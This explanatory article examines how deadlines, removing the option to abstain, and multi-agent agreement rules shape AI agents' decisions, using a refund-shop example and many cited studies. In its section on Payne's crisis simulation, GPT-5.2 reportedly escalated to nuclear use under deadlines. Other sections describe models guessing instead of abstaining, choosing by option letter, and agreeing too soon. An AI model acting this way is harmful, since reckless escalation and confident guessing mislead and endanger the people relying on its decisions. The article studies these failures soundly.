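To decide when to stop, an agent needs to know both the time and whether its answer is good enough. With no time limit, Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes, however complex the task, and passed 82% of the tests on its rebuilt programs. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and passed 97%. Sol overrated its own work by 7 points on average, while Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15. On one program both rated themselves at around 70%, when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. Extra time won't help an agent that stops early because it wrongly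 believes it has finished.

The software an agent runs in also affects when it stops. GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. A developer testing whether a countdown makes an agent finish too early therefore needs to compare runs in the same software.

### Whether a deadline changes the decision

In the job negotiation, the countdown made agents more likely to accept a given offer instead of making a counter-offer. Offers were about as good on average as they were without the countdown, though the value of the final offers varied almost twice as much. But when Qwen3-8B saw a countdown with its reasoning turned off, the combined value of its final offers fell from about 9,100 to 6,500 points, without closing more deals.

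*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much larger change. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and both actions took effect at once. The more aggressive side usually gained territory. A side won immediately if its lead was large enough. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

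Nine games had no deadline beyond a maximum of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the agents knew that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Payne scores each action on a scale that reaches 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's most extreme action per game had a median score of 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With deadlines, the median rose to 900, which lies between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning.

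The win record alone is weak evidence. If deadlines had no effect, the six wins could have fallen anywhere among the twelve games. The chance that none would fall among the four open-ended games is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{6}}{\binom{12}{6}} = \frac{28}{924} \approx 0.03.$$

The p-value is about 0.06 in a two-sided test, which also counts the equally likely opposite result, wins in all four open-ended games. The mix of opponents also differed. Claude, which won every open-ended game it played against a rival, was the opponent in three of the four open-ended games but only three of the eight deadline games.

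The change in escalation is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight of its deadline games. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.003, although two of the six open-ended appearances come from a single game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Something about the deadline games made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but it may not have been the deadlines, because the games also differed in other ways.

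### What else changed with the deadline

Payne gave the deadline games different stories from the open-ended ones, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. The open-ended stories were about alliances and rising powers, while the deadline stories often encouraged nuclear escalation directly. In one deadline story, the agents read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, their government faced destruction and "all options must be considered". In a third, one side read that it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence.

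In the story about an imminent attack, GPT-5.2 issued its final nuclear warning on turn five of a game that could have lasted fifteen. The threat of attack explains that move better than a deadline ten turns away.

The fourth deadline story, about mining rights, is better evidence that the deadline has an effect, because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The side with more territory after turn 15 wins all the rights. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games with this story and won both. In one, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a limited nuclear strike, writing that "there is no future turn to recover".

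Even this move may not have been a reaction to time pressure, because GPT-5.2 had as long to think on turn 15 as on turn one. The deadline changed the value of its options. A nuclear strike on an earlier turn could provoke a nuclear response, but after the last turn the opponent could not respond. A calm player who wanted only to win might have made the same choice. In the job negotiation, by contrast, the remaining time shrank as the agents talked.

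Payne proposes that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a strong reluctance to escalate, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The rules of the game alone can explain the strike on the last turn, but not why GPT-5.2 stayed restrained while losing in the open-ended games, so both explanations may be partly right. The other models' average aggression barely changed with a deadline, which suggests that whatever affected GPT-5.2 doesn't affect every model.

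GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident. In Payne's simulation, a nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. Payne writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it too, but he explains in his main discussion and an appendix that it didn't.

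These accidents also raise the median of 900. Payne's results by scenario imply that GPT-5.2's peaks in the eight deadline games were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1,000 and 1,000. Replacing the two highest with the actions GPT-5.2 chose, 950 and 725, lowers the median to about 790, which is still far above 175.

These results do not show that a deadline can make an agent decide when it would otherwise refuse, because every turn required an action and GPT-5.2 always chose one. Its actions were cautious in the open-ended games and aggressive in the games with deadlines. For the refund shop, the equivalent would be an agent that normally refers doubtful claims to a person but starts to approve or reject them as its turns run out. The shop would see more claims settled and might mistake this for an improvement.

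Payne could test whether the deadline itself has this effect by running the mining story without a deadline and the alliance story with a limit of 15 turns. In an appendix, he mentions earlier rounds of the imminent-attack story without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds are the right kind of comparison, but he gives no counts for them, and elsewhere he lists only the alliance and rising-power stories as open-ended.

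For a cleaner test, the shop could take 100 old claims for which it knows the right ruling and have the agent decide each one several times with a countdown and several times without. The policy, the turn limit and the rule for claims still open at the end should stay the same. That rule matters because an agent told that open claims lapse has a reason to approve doubtful ones before time runs out. If the countdown only helps the agent finish, more claims will get the right ruling and few rulings will change. If referrals turn into wrong approvals or rejections, the countdown is changing the agent's decisions as well as their timing.

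## Removing the option not to decide

A countdown may have the side effect of making an agent rule on claims it would otherwise refer to a person. A developer can do the same thing deliberately by removing "refer" from the list of permitted decisions, so that the agent has to approve or reject every claim.

### Two ways to restrict an answer

The simplest way to remove the option not to decide is to tell the model which answers it may give. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used a prompt stating that a reply "must contain ONLY ONE of these exact phrases", followed by a list from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". A model can ignore such an instruction. For example, a refund agent might still write that it would rather refer the claim.

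The other way is to change the probabilities the software uses to pick each token. Before each pick, it works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they sum to one. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this for outputs that must follow a formal grammar, and notes that it requires access to the model's probabilities at each step. As *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, the procedure guarantees only that the output has a valid form.

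### The refund claim without "refer"

Suppose each of the three decisions is a single token. After looking at the blurred photo, the model puts 0.90 on "refer", 0.06 on "approve" and 0.04 on "reject". If the software disallows "refer", the probability of "approve" becomes

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06+0.04} = 0.60,$$

and "reject" gets 0.40. The ratio between them is still three to two. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines a faithful restriction as one that preserves such ratios, so by that standard nothing has gone wrong. But the 0.60 rests on only a tenth of the model's original probability. A model that started with 0.60 on "approve", 0.40 on "reject" and nothing on "refer" would report exactly the same figure. The shop can distinguish the two only if its software saves the probabilities from before the restriction.

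Restricting a model to permitted answers can also distort its choices when an answer takes several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1, with every string equally likely. Software then limits it to 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each should come up one time in 17. But the model still starts with 0 half the time, and the software then allows only more zeros, so it writes 00000 in half of all runs.

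Blocking "refer" one token at a time could reverse the decision on the kettle. Suppose the model writes "refer" as "re" and "fer", and "reject" as "re" and "ject". The first token "re" has a probability of 0.94, and the software allows it because it could still become "reject". The software then blocks "fer" and leaves only "ject". The agent now rejects the claim 94% of the time instead of 40%, and nearly all of those rejections would have been referrals. Labels that start with different tokens avoid this problem.

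### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right ruling earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and abstaining scores zero. If the agent's ruling is right with probability $p$, its expected score is $p - c(1-p)$. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the agent should rule only if its confidence exceeds 0.75. If it is forced to rule at 0.60 confidence, the expected value is $0.60 - 3 \times 0.40 = -0.60$, so the shop would do better with no ruling.

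This assumes that rulings reported at 0.60 are right 60% of the time. The restricted figure only compares the probabilities of two words, so the shop should check it against old claims where it knows the right ruling.

Abstaining also has a cost if the customer is waiting. If that cost is $d$ points, a ruling is better when $p - c(1-p) > -d$, which gives

$$p > \frac{c-d}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the bar falls to 0.60 when $d$ reaches 0.6. Suppose a right ruling is worth £20 to the shop and a wrong one costs it £60. A forced ruling with a 0.60 chance of being right then loses £12 on average, so ruling is better once an open claim costs the shop more than £12. At the £2 a day assumed earlier, that takes six days. If an open claim costs more than £20, the agent should always rule and removing "refer" does no harm, because the likelier of two rulings has at least a one-half chance of being right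 and so loses at most £20 on average.

Handing the claim to a person is worth more than only abstaining. If that person rules correctly, the shop still earns its £20, so a handover is better than a forced ruling at 0.60 as long as the delay and staff time cost less than £32.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) states in the prompt how many points the model gets for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Its questions have four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If a refusal scores zero, a right answer gains 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, a blind guess gains 1.25 points on average. With the 8 and the 1 swapped, it loses 5.75 on average. A developer could set the refusal score to show an agent how harmful a delay is.

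### Thinking time and confidence

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested how thinking time affects the choice between answering and abstaining. They gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME with thinking budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens, and used budget forcing to make each run exactly as long as its budget. Every answer was a three-digit number, and they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to those digits. They discarded answers whose confidence did not exceed a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

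They considered three scoring rules. Under "exam odds" a wrong answer loses no points, under "Jeopardy odds" it loses as many as a right answer gains, and under "high-stakes odds" it loses 20 times as many. The formula above gives confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5 and about 0.95, respectively.

With a confidence threshold of 0, the models answered every question, and accuracy rose with the thinking budget. At 0.95, they answered few questions on small budgets, but those answers were very accurate. Longer thinking increased the models' average confidence in their correct answers, so more correct answers passed the threshold. Some wrong answers passed too, so accuracy among the answered questions could fall while the number of correct answers grew.

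The two models improved about equally under exam odds. Under Jeopardy odds with the 0.95 threshold, both did much better than when they answered everything, but R1 pulled well ahead of s1 at larger budgets. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more cleanly, and abstaining helps only if a model's confidence distinguishes the two. Suppose two models each get 18 of 30 problems right, which scores 6 points under Jeopardy odds if they answer everything. One has low confidence in ten of its wrong answers and two of its right ones. If it abstains on those twelve, it keeps 16 right and two wrong, and scores 14. The other has low confidence in six wrong answers and six right ones, so abstaining on them leaves its score at 6.

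The experiment was small, covering 30 problems from one contest and two models from early 2025. Jurayj and colleagues don't claim that 0.95 is the best threshold, and they don't include a penalty for abstaining, though they expect their conclusions to hold with one. Still, the results suggest that a developer who sets a tight limit has more reason to keep "refer" available, because a model given little time will have fewer answers that meet the threshold.

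### Questions that should go unanswered

All the AIME problems had an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that often have no answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The main measure was the share of these unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out what was wrong with the question counted as abstaining.

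Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining on unanswerable questions. Training for reasoning made them worse at it, by 24% on average when two reasoning models were compared with the ordinary models they came from. Kirichenko and colleagues also made one model stop thinking and give a final answer at five different limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, accuracy on the answerable problems rose, while abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed flat in one set of arithmetic problems and fell in another. The software controlled only when the model answered, so it could still have written "I don't know" each time.

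More thinking helped with abstention in one study but not in the other, partly because the studies measured abstention differently. Jurayj and colleagues used software that discarded the model's low-probability answers, whereas in *AbstentionBench* the model had to say that it would not answer. A shop might therefore catch more doubtful rulings by setting a minimum probability than by waiting for the agent to write "refer". Neither study shows whether a missing photo would lower the probability of the agent's ruling.

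A prompt that described when to abstain made the models abstain more often without causing many unnecessary refusals. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can behave very differently, as OpenAI's Astra did in the science test described earlier. Another language model judged the replies, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people had checked.

The wording of an answer isn't much help in spotting errors either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. At that rate, a shop that sent only hedged rulings to a person would miss three quarters of the errors.

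### Scores that reward guessing

Developers may also remove abstention unintentionally through how they score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the formula above with $c = 0$, so the bar is zero and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score this way. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They made the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

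Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering gains points on average only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$. (They print a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but their formula gives 3.) The index in Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) already penalizes wrong answers, and gives zero to a model with as many wrong answers as right ones.

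The argument proves that guessing maximizes the score on such tests, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from training towards those scores. *AbstentionBench* offers some evidence that such training matters. In models saved at successive stages of training, abstention fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems that software could check. By the same logic, a shop that rates its agents only on how many claims they settle correctly gives them no reason to use "refer", even if that option stays on the list.

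### Whether a forced choice reveals a leaning

The 0.60 on "approve" might reflect a weak leaning towards approval that the "refer" option had hidden, or the restriction might have produced it. Researchers have had the same dispute about political and moral questionnaires.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave the test to language models had forced them to choose. One described forcing a choice as giving a model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". Without forcing, five of the ten models they tested never or almost never picked an option, and no model picked one more than 76% of the time. Most of the replies without a choice gave arguments for both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that a choice a model makes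 only when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about its values.

They then tried stronger instructions, up to a claim that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. They also reworded the question slightly for two compliant models, for example by asking for a "view" instead of "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and a Mistral model on 14, although both ran at temperature 0. When the two models had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post, they mostly disagreed with 19 and 23 propositions, respectively, that they had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format. No proposition moved the other way, so the format seems to push answers in one direction as well as making them less stable.

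Even these models from 2023 did not contradict themselves on most propositions when the question changed. Later evidence from 24 models supports both positions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral, whereas a forced version would have recorded a preference every time.

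Mahajan and colleagues ranked values by the preferences a model expressed when it was free not to choose, then compared the ranking with the same model's choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas where it had to pick a side. For Llama-3.1-405B the correlation was about 0.7, up from 0.2 when the model also had to choose in the value comparisons. So its forced choices in the dilemmas reflected priorities it also expressed when it didn't have to choose.

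*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) likewise found that forcing a choice left a pattern intact. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, and either chose one of three ways to handle its emotions or rated each from 1 to 5. Every significant link between a character's personality and its behavior had the same direction in both formats. Because the leanings came from the assigned characters, the result shows that a forced choice can detect a leaning, but not whether a model has one without an assigned character.

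*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test partly by citing earlier work that found models lean the same way on different questionnaires. This agreement is weaker support if the questionnaires are all multiple-choice, because the format could bias the results of each in the same way.

### Testing for a leaning

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) sets out the basic test, which is that a model should give the same answer when someone asks the same question in different ways. The shop could run the kettle claim 40 times without "refer", listing "approve" first in half the runs and "reject" first in the other half. Here are two possible results:

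| "Approve" listed first | "Reject" listed first | Approvals overall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 approve | 12 of 20 approve | 60% | A weak leaning towards approval |
| 20 of 20 approve | 4 of 20 approve | 60% | A habit of picking the first option |

The overall figure is the same, so the shop has to look at each order separately.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found extreme cases of models choosing by letter rather than by content. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with options labeled A and B, 40 times each, and swapped the options in half the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time, so it looked perfectly balanced between the two positions when averaged over both orders. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, chose the same position in 93% of runs, changing its letter when the options moved.

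DeepSeek-V4-Flash favored the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, and Opus did so on 61% of them. A model that picked at random would do so on about 34%. Opus's share fell to 39% when Won and colleagues used Anthropic's API instead of its command-line tool, and to 22% when they also turned on reasoning. DeepSeek's share also fell to 22% with reasoning on. Won and colleagues caution that the answers given with reasoning don't necessarily reflect the models' "true" values. For the shop, the lesson is to let the agent reason freely and restrict only the final ruling.

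Comparing that ruling with one the agent writes in its own words also helps. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarizes experiments in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model then wrote. The written answers were also more robust when researchers reordered the options.

A stable answer may still have nothing to do with the claim, since an agent that rejects everything passes every test of wording and order. The shop should therefore also change a fact that ought to matter, for example by replacing the blurred photo with a clear one of a cracked kettle and then with one of an intact kettle. If the ruling changes with the photo but not with the wording, the agent is responding to the evidence. The way it leans when shown the blurred photo may then be worth recording, even if 0.60 is too low to act on. The agent could refer the claim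 with a note that it leans towards approval, which the person who takes over can use or ignore.

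## Groups of agents that must agree

The shop might have a fraud-check agent and a customer service agent both rule on the kettle claim, and the shop would act only when they agree. A turn limit ends their discussion but may leave the shop with two opposite rulings.

### How a group stalls while every member answers

Suppose both agents reply within seconds and are willing to compromise. In round one, the fraud agent votes to reject and the service agent votes to approve. Each finds the other's reasons convincing, so they swap votes in round two and still disagree. They could swap again in round three. A time limit on each reply doesn't prevent this, because every reply arrives on time.

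*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests agents on a similar problem with shared resources. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and an agent needs both forks beside it to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. A run counts as stuck as soon as every fork is in use and nobody can eat, even though an agent could put its fork down on the next move. When the agents moved simultaneously and without talking, 25% of runs got stuck with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random got stuck in only 13% of runs.

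Gemini's rate fell to zero when the agents moved one at a time. It also fell to zero when they exchanged three rounds of messages before each move, and when a rule made even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left first. A single round of messages hardly helped, leaving the rate at 87%, probably because agents that all announce the same plan at once need another round to change it. Taking turns didn't help Claude, which got stuck in 60% of those runs, largely because it kept choosing to wait.

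The refund agents could also take turns. If the service agent replies only after it has read the fraud agent's latest vote, the two can't swap sides at the same moment.

### Agreement and correctness

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, set out three classical requirements for a group decision. Termination, a liveness property, means that every working member eventually decides. Agreement means that no two of them decide differently. Validity means that a working member proposed the chosen value. None of the three requires the decision to be right. If every agent proposes to reject a good claim, the group can reject it and still meet all three requirements.

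*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) measured agreement and accuracy separately for Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. Six agents held different facts about the coming week and estimated how many workers a site would need in each of three roles. Two facts described the same contract in different units, and another canceled a contract. After ten rounds, the median of the six estimates became the group's answer. The agents counted as agreeing if their estimates for each role were within one worker of each other. The table shows the outcomes of 240 runs in which the agents explained their estimates and 240 in which they sent only numbers.

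| Result after ten rounds | With explanations | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer, members agree | 92 | 1 |
| Accurate answer, members disagree | 72 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, members agree | 8 | 37 |
| Wrong answer, members disagree | 68 | 201 |

Gao never asked the agents to agree, so their disagreement doesn't mean they failed at their task. But a developer who required agreement would have kept 72 groups talking even though each group's median was already accurate. With numbers only, nearly every group that agreed was wrong.

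Groups can also agree too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts records of failed conversations by cause. In 1,913 of the 2,677 records where the group's way of deciding was at fault, the agents agreed too soon, often because they treated each other's agreement as evidence.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number, with no number better than another. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it proposes a number and gives a reason, reads the other proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, and otherwise times out after 50 rounds. The agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number at the end and one of them started with it.

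Even with no hostile members, only 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid agreement.

| Runs without hostile members | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned of possible saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

A simple rule would have solved this task every time. If each agent adopted the lowest number from round one, they would all propose the same number in round two and could stop.

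Warning the agents about saboteurs reduced agreement even though there were none, and runs without the warning converged in half the time. Berdoz and colleagues describe the prompt without the warning as leaving out any reference to saboteurs, but the version they print states that there are none and tells the agents to trust each other. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this reassurance.

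They then added one to four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Valid agreement became rarer, but the groups that failed mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule may have contributed. With four saboteurs among twelve agents, the two thirds needed to stop is eight votes, so a single hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the run going.

Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family. A newer model did much better on a harder task in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026). In that study, 36 agents chose between red and blue, and each saw only its neighbors' choices. Half earned 20 pence if everyone chose red and 15 pence if everyone chose blue, and the other half the reverse. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180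 games (72%). Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160 (8%), although they played under a wider range of conditions. In similar experiments with people, success rates ranged from 18% to 95%.

Sol gave up its preferred color more readily when most of its neighbors had chosen the other one. But even Sol never reached agreement in a network of nine tight clusters when the agents couldn't send messages. Jones and colleagues also stopped their games after 50 rounds, but expect a higher limit would have made little difference. Most successful groups agreed within 30 rounds, and the typical failed group had stopped getting closer to unanimity by then.

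### A theorem about waiting

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of programs will agree on one of two values in finite time if one program may crash and messages can take any length of time to arrive. This holds even if every message eventually arrives, because the other programs can't tell a crashed program from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever. If they go ahead without it, it may still be running and act on information that leads to the opposite decision.

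The proof assumes that some protocol guarantees a decision, then derives a contradiction. Suppose three agents use this protocol to approve or reject a refund. A situation is "open" if either decision is still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive.

Some starting situation must be open. Suppose the protocol approves if all three agents start in favor and rejects if all three start against. (The proof needs only the weaker assumption that both rulings are possible.) We can get from all against to all in favor by changing one agent's starting opinion at a time. If no starting situation were open, one of these changes would turn a certain rejection into a certain approval. But the agent whose opinion changed might crash before it sends anything. The other two would then see no difference between the two situations and would reach the same ruling in both, so rejection can't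 have been certain in one and approval certain in the other.

The group can also stay open while any particular message arrives. Suppose instead that a message to the fraud agent always settled the ruling, whenever it arrived. Then there would be two situations, one step apart, where the message leads to approval in the first and rejection in the second. If another agent takes that step, the step and the message can come in either order with the same result, so the same situation would lead to both rulings, which is impossible. If the fraud agent takes the step, suppose it goes silent beforehand. The others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But if it was only slow, its next steps can still lead to either ruling, including the one the others rejected.

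Repeating this argument produces a run in which every message eventually arrives but the group never decides. No agent crashes in that run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the others can't safely wait for an agent that may have crashed.

Fischer and colleagues point out that practical systems can avoid the problem by changing the assumptions. A timeout relaxes the assumption that delays have no limit by treating an agent as crashed if it stays silent for too long. That limit is hard to choose for language models. When Ruan and colleagues gave AIME problems to three models, the fastest took about 6 seconds per round and the slowest about 371. A one-minute timeout would often exclude a model that was still working.

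A protocol can drop the assumption of determinism by letting agents choose at random. If two deadlocked agents each flip a coin to choose a ruling, they match half the time, and the chance that they still disagree after ten rounds is $1/2^{10}$, about one in a thousand. They could in theory disagree forever, but the probability is zero.

The theorem doesn't explain the failures that Berdoz and colleagues found, because their agents moved in synchronized rounds, every message arrived on time, and no agent crashed. Under those conditions, there are protocols that guarantee agreement, but the models didn't follow one.

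### Filtering the proposals

Software can apply part of such a protocol for the agents. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested this in a similar number game with 15 honest agents, all running a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and varying numbers of saboteurs. Before each honest agent makes its next proposal, the software removes the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest numbers that agent has received, where $B$ is the number of saboteurs. With two saboteurs and the proposals 1, 17, 19, 20, 22, 23 and 49, for example, the agent sees only 19, 20 and 22. The filter discards some honest proposals too, but the remaining proposals are close together.

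In the classical method, each agent then computes its next proposal with a fixed formula. This guarantees agreement to within a small margin if everyone can message everyone and the whole group has at least $3B+1$ members. Anand and Pappas let the language model choose the next number instead, so the guarantee no longer applies, but the filter still worked well. With two or four saboteurs and three temperature settings, groups agreed in 59 of 60 runs with the filter and 17 of 60 without it. Extra rounds did not make up for the lack of a filter. With six or nine saboteurs, unfiltered groups agreed in at most one run in ten, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

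The filter helped even in groups without saboteurs. Removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised agreement from 60% to 100%, although each figure comes from only ten runs. With 15 agents, this leaves about three numbers near the middle, so the agents have little left to disagree about.

The saboteurs in these tests were easy to stop, because they proposed numbers near 0 or 50 and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a saboteur could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range. Their agents didn't have to vote to stop and could settle on a number that nobody had started with, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues.

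The shop could use a filter like this to agree on the size of a partial refund, but it is less useful for deciding whether to approve or reject one. If five agents each vote 1 to approve or 0 to reject, removing the two highest and two lowest votes leaves the middle one, which is the majority's choice.

### Ending a deadlock

If the agents still disagree at the limit, the shop needs a rule for split decisions. Suppose three agents judge each claim independently and each is right 80% of the time. They are unanimous on $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 52\%$ of claims and split on the other 48%. The last column of the table shows the results for all claims, including the unanimous ones.

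| Rule for a split | What it guarantees | What it gives up | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A ruling, if an odd number of agents vote and there are two options | The minority's evidence, even if it is decisive | 90% right, 10% wrong |
| One agent acts as chair | A ruling whenever the chair answers | Protection against the chair's mistakes | 80% right, 20% wrong |
| Random pick of one agent's ruling | A ruling every time | Consistency, as identical claims can get different rulings | 80% right, 20% wrong |
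| Default of referring the claim to a person | An outcome every time | Automatic rulings on nearly half of claims | 51% right, 1% wrong, 48% referred |

A majority vote does best among the rules that always give a ruling, but only because the agents make independent mistakes. If the shop runs three copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single copy.

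Votes can also tie. In Kaesberg (2024), *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, groups of agents running Llama 3 answered multiple-choice questions. When each agent had one vote, 99% of groups decided in the first round of voting. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of discussions went to the five-round limit. If the vote was still tied then, the software used the first agent's answer. Accuracy was 43% under this rule, compared with 53% for single votes.

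Voting has another weakness when there isn't enough information to answer the question. Kaesberg found that when groups were asked about a text that didn't contain the answer, they did better if they had to reach consensus than if they voted. So a vote on the blurred photo of the kettle may produce a ruling where a longer discussion would have ended in a referral.

*L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, combines the two approaches by asking for unanimity first and accepting a two-thirds majority at the turn limit. A group of five can then overrule a lone holdout, but a group of four that splits evenly still has no decision.

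A chair that judges claims no better than its colleagues is only as accurate as a randomly chosen agent. It can do better if it reads everyone's arguments first. In Kaesberg's tests, a separate judge agent that did this never produced a tie and was about as accurate as single votes on the same questions. However, the decision then depends on one agent. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) notes that a system with an elected leader has to hold resource-intensive new elections if several leaders in a row are faulty. The chair also needs its own timeout, in case it never answers.

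A random pick makes sense when the options are about equally good, as in the number game. It would be hard to justify to a customer whose refund claim was rejected at random.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a default outcome when a debate reaches its limit: the software reports no consensus and shows a person the votes cast with high confidence. This can interrupt a group that would have agreed a round or two later, but the person can still use the group's work. Defaults that favor one side are riskier. If undecided claims lapse, for example, an agent instructed to prevent fraud gets the result it argues for by never changing its vote.

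With only the fraud agent and the service agent, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. If the shop adds a third agent, that agent's vote decides every disagreement between the first two, so it is in effect a chair. The shop should check the third agent's accuracy on the claims the other two disagree on, which are likely to be harder than average.

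## How people decide under deadlines

When the shop's agents can't settle a claim, they pass it to a member of staff, who may also have only a few minutes to decide. Psychologists have studied decisions under deadlines for decades, often with tasks that last a second or two. Some of their results follow from arithmetic that applies to any decision-maker, including a computer program, while others depend on human reflexes, stress or fatigue.

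### Evidence and thresholds

In a sequential-sampling model, a person receives noisy signals one after another, tracks how far one option is ahead, and chooses when the lead reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions more accurate but slower. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt and Australian researchers collaborate to solve decades-long debate about decision making* (2020), psychologists have worked with this idea for 70 years.

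Suppose a staff member has to decide whether the kettle cracked in transit. She starts with no leaning and collects clues one at a time, such as the state of the box or a note from the courier. Each clue points to the truth 60% of the time, independently of the others. A clue in favor of a ruling multiplies the odds on it by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and a clue against it divides them by 1.5. Only the lead matters, so six clues to none is worth the same as sixteen to ten. A ruling that leads by $k$ clues is right with probability

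$$\frac{1.5^k}{1+1.5^k}.$$

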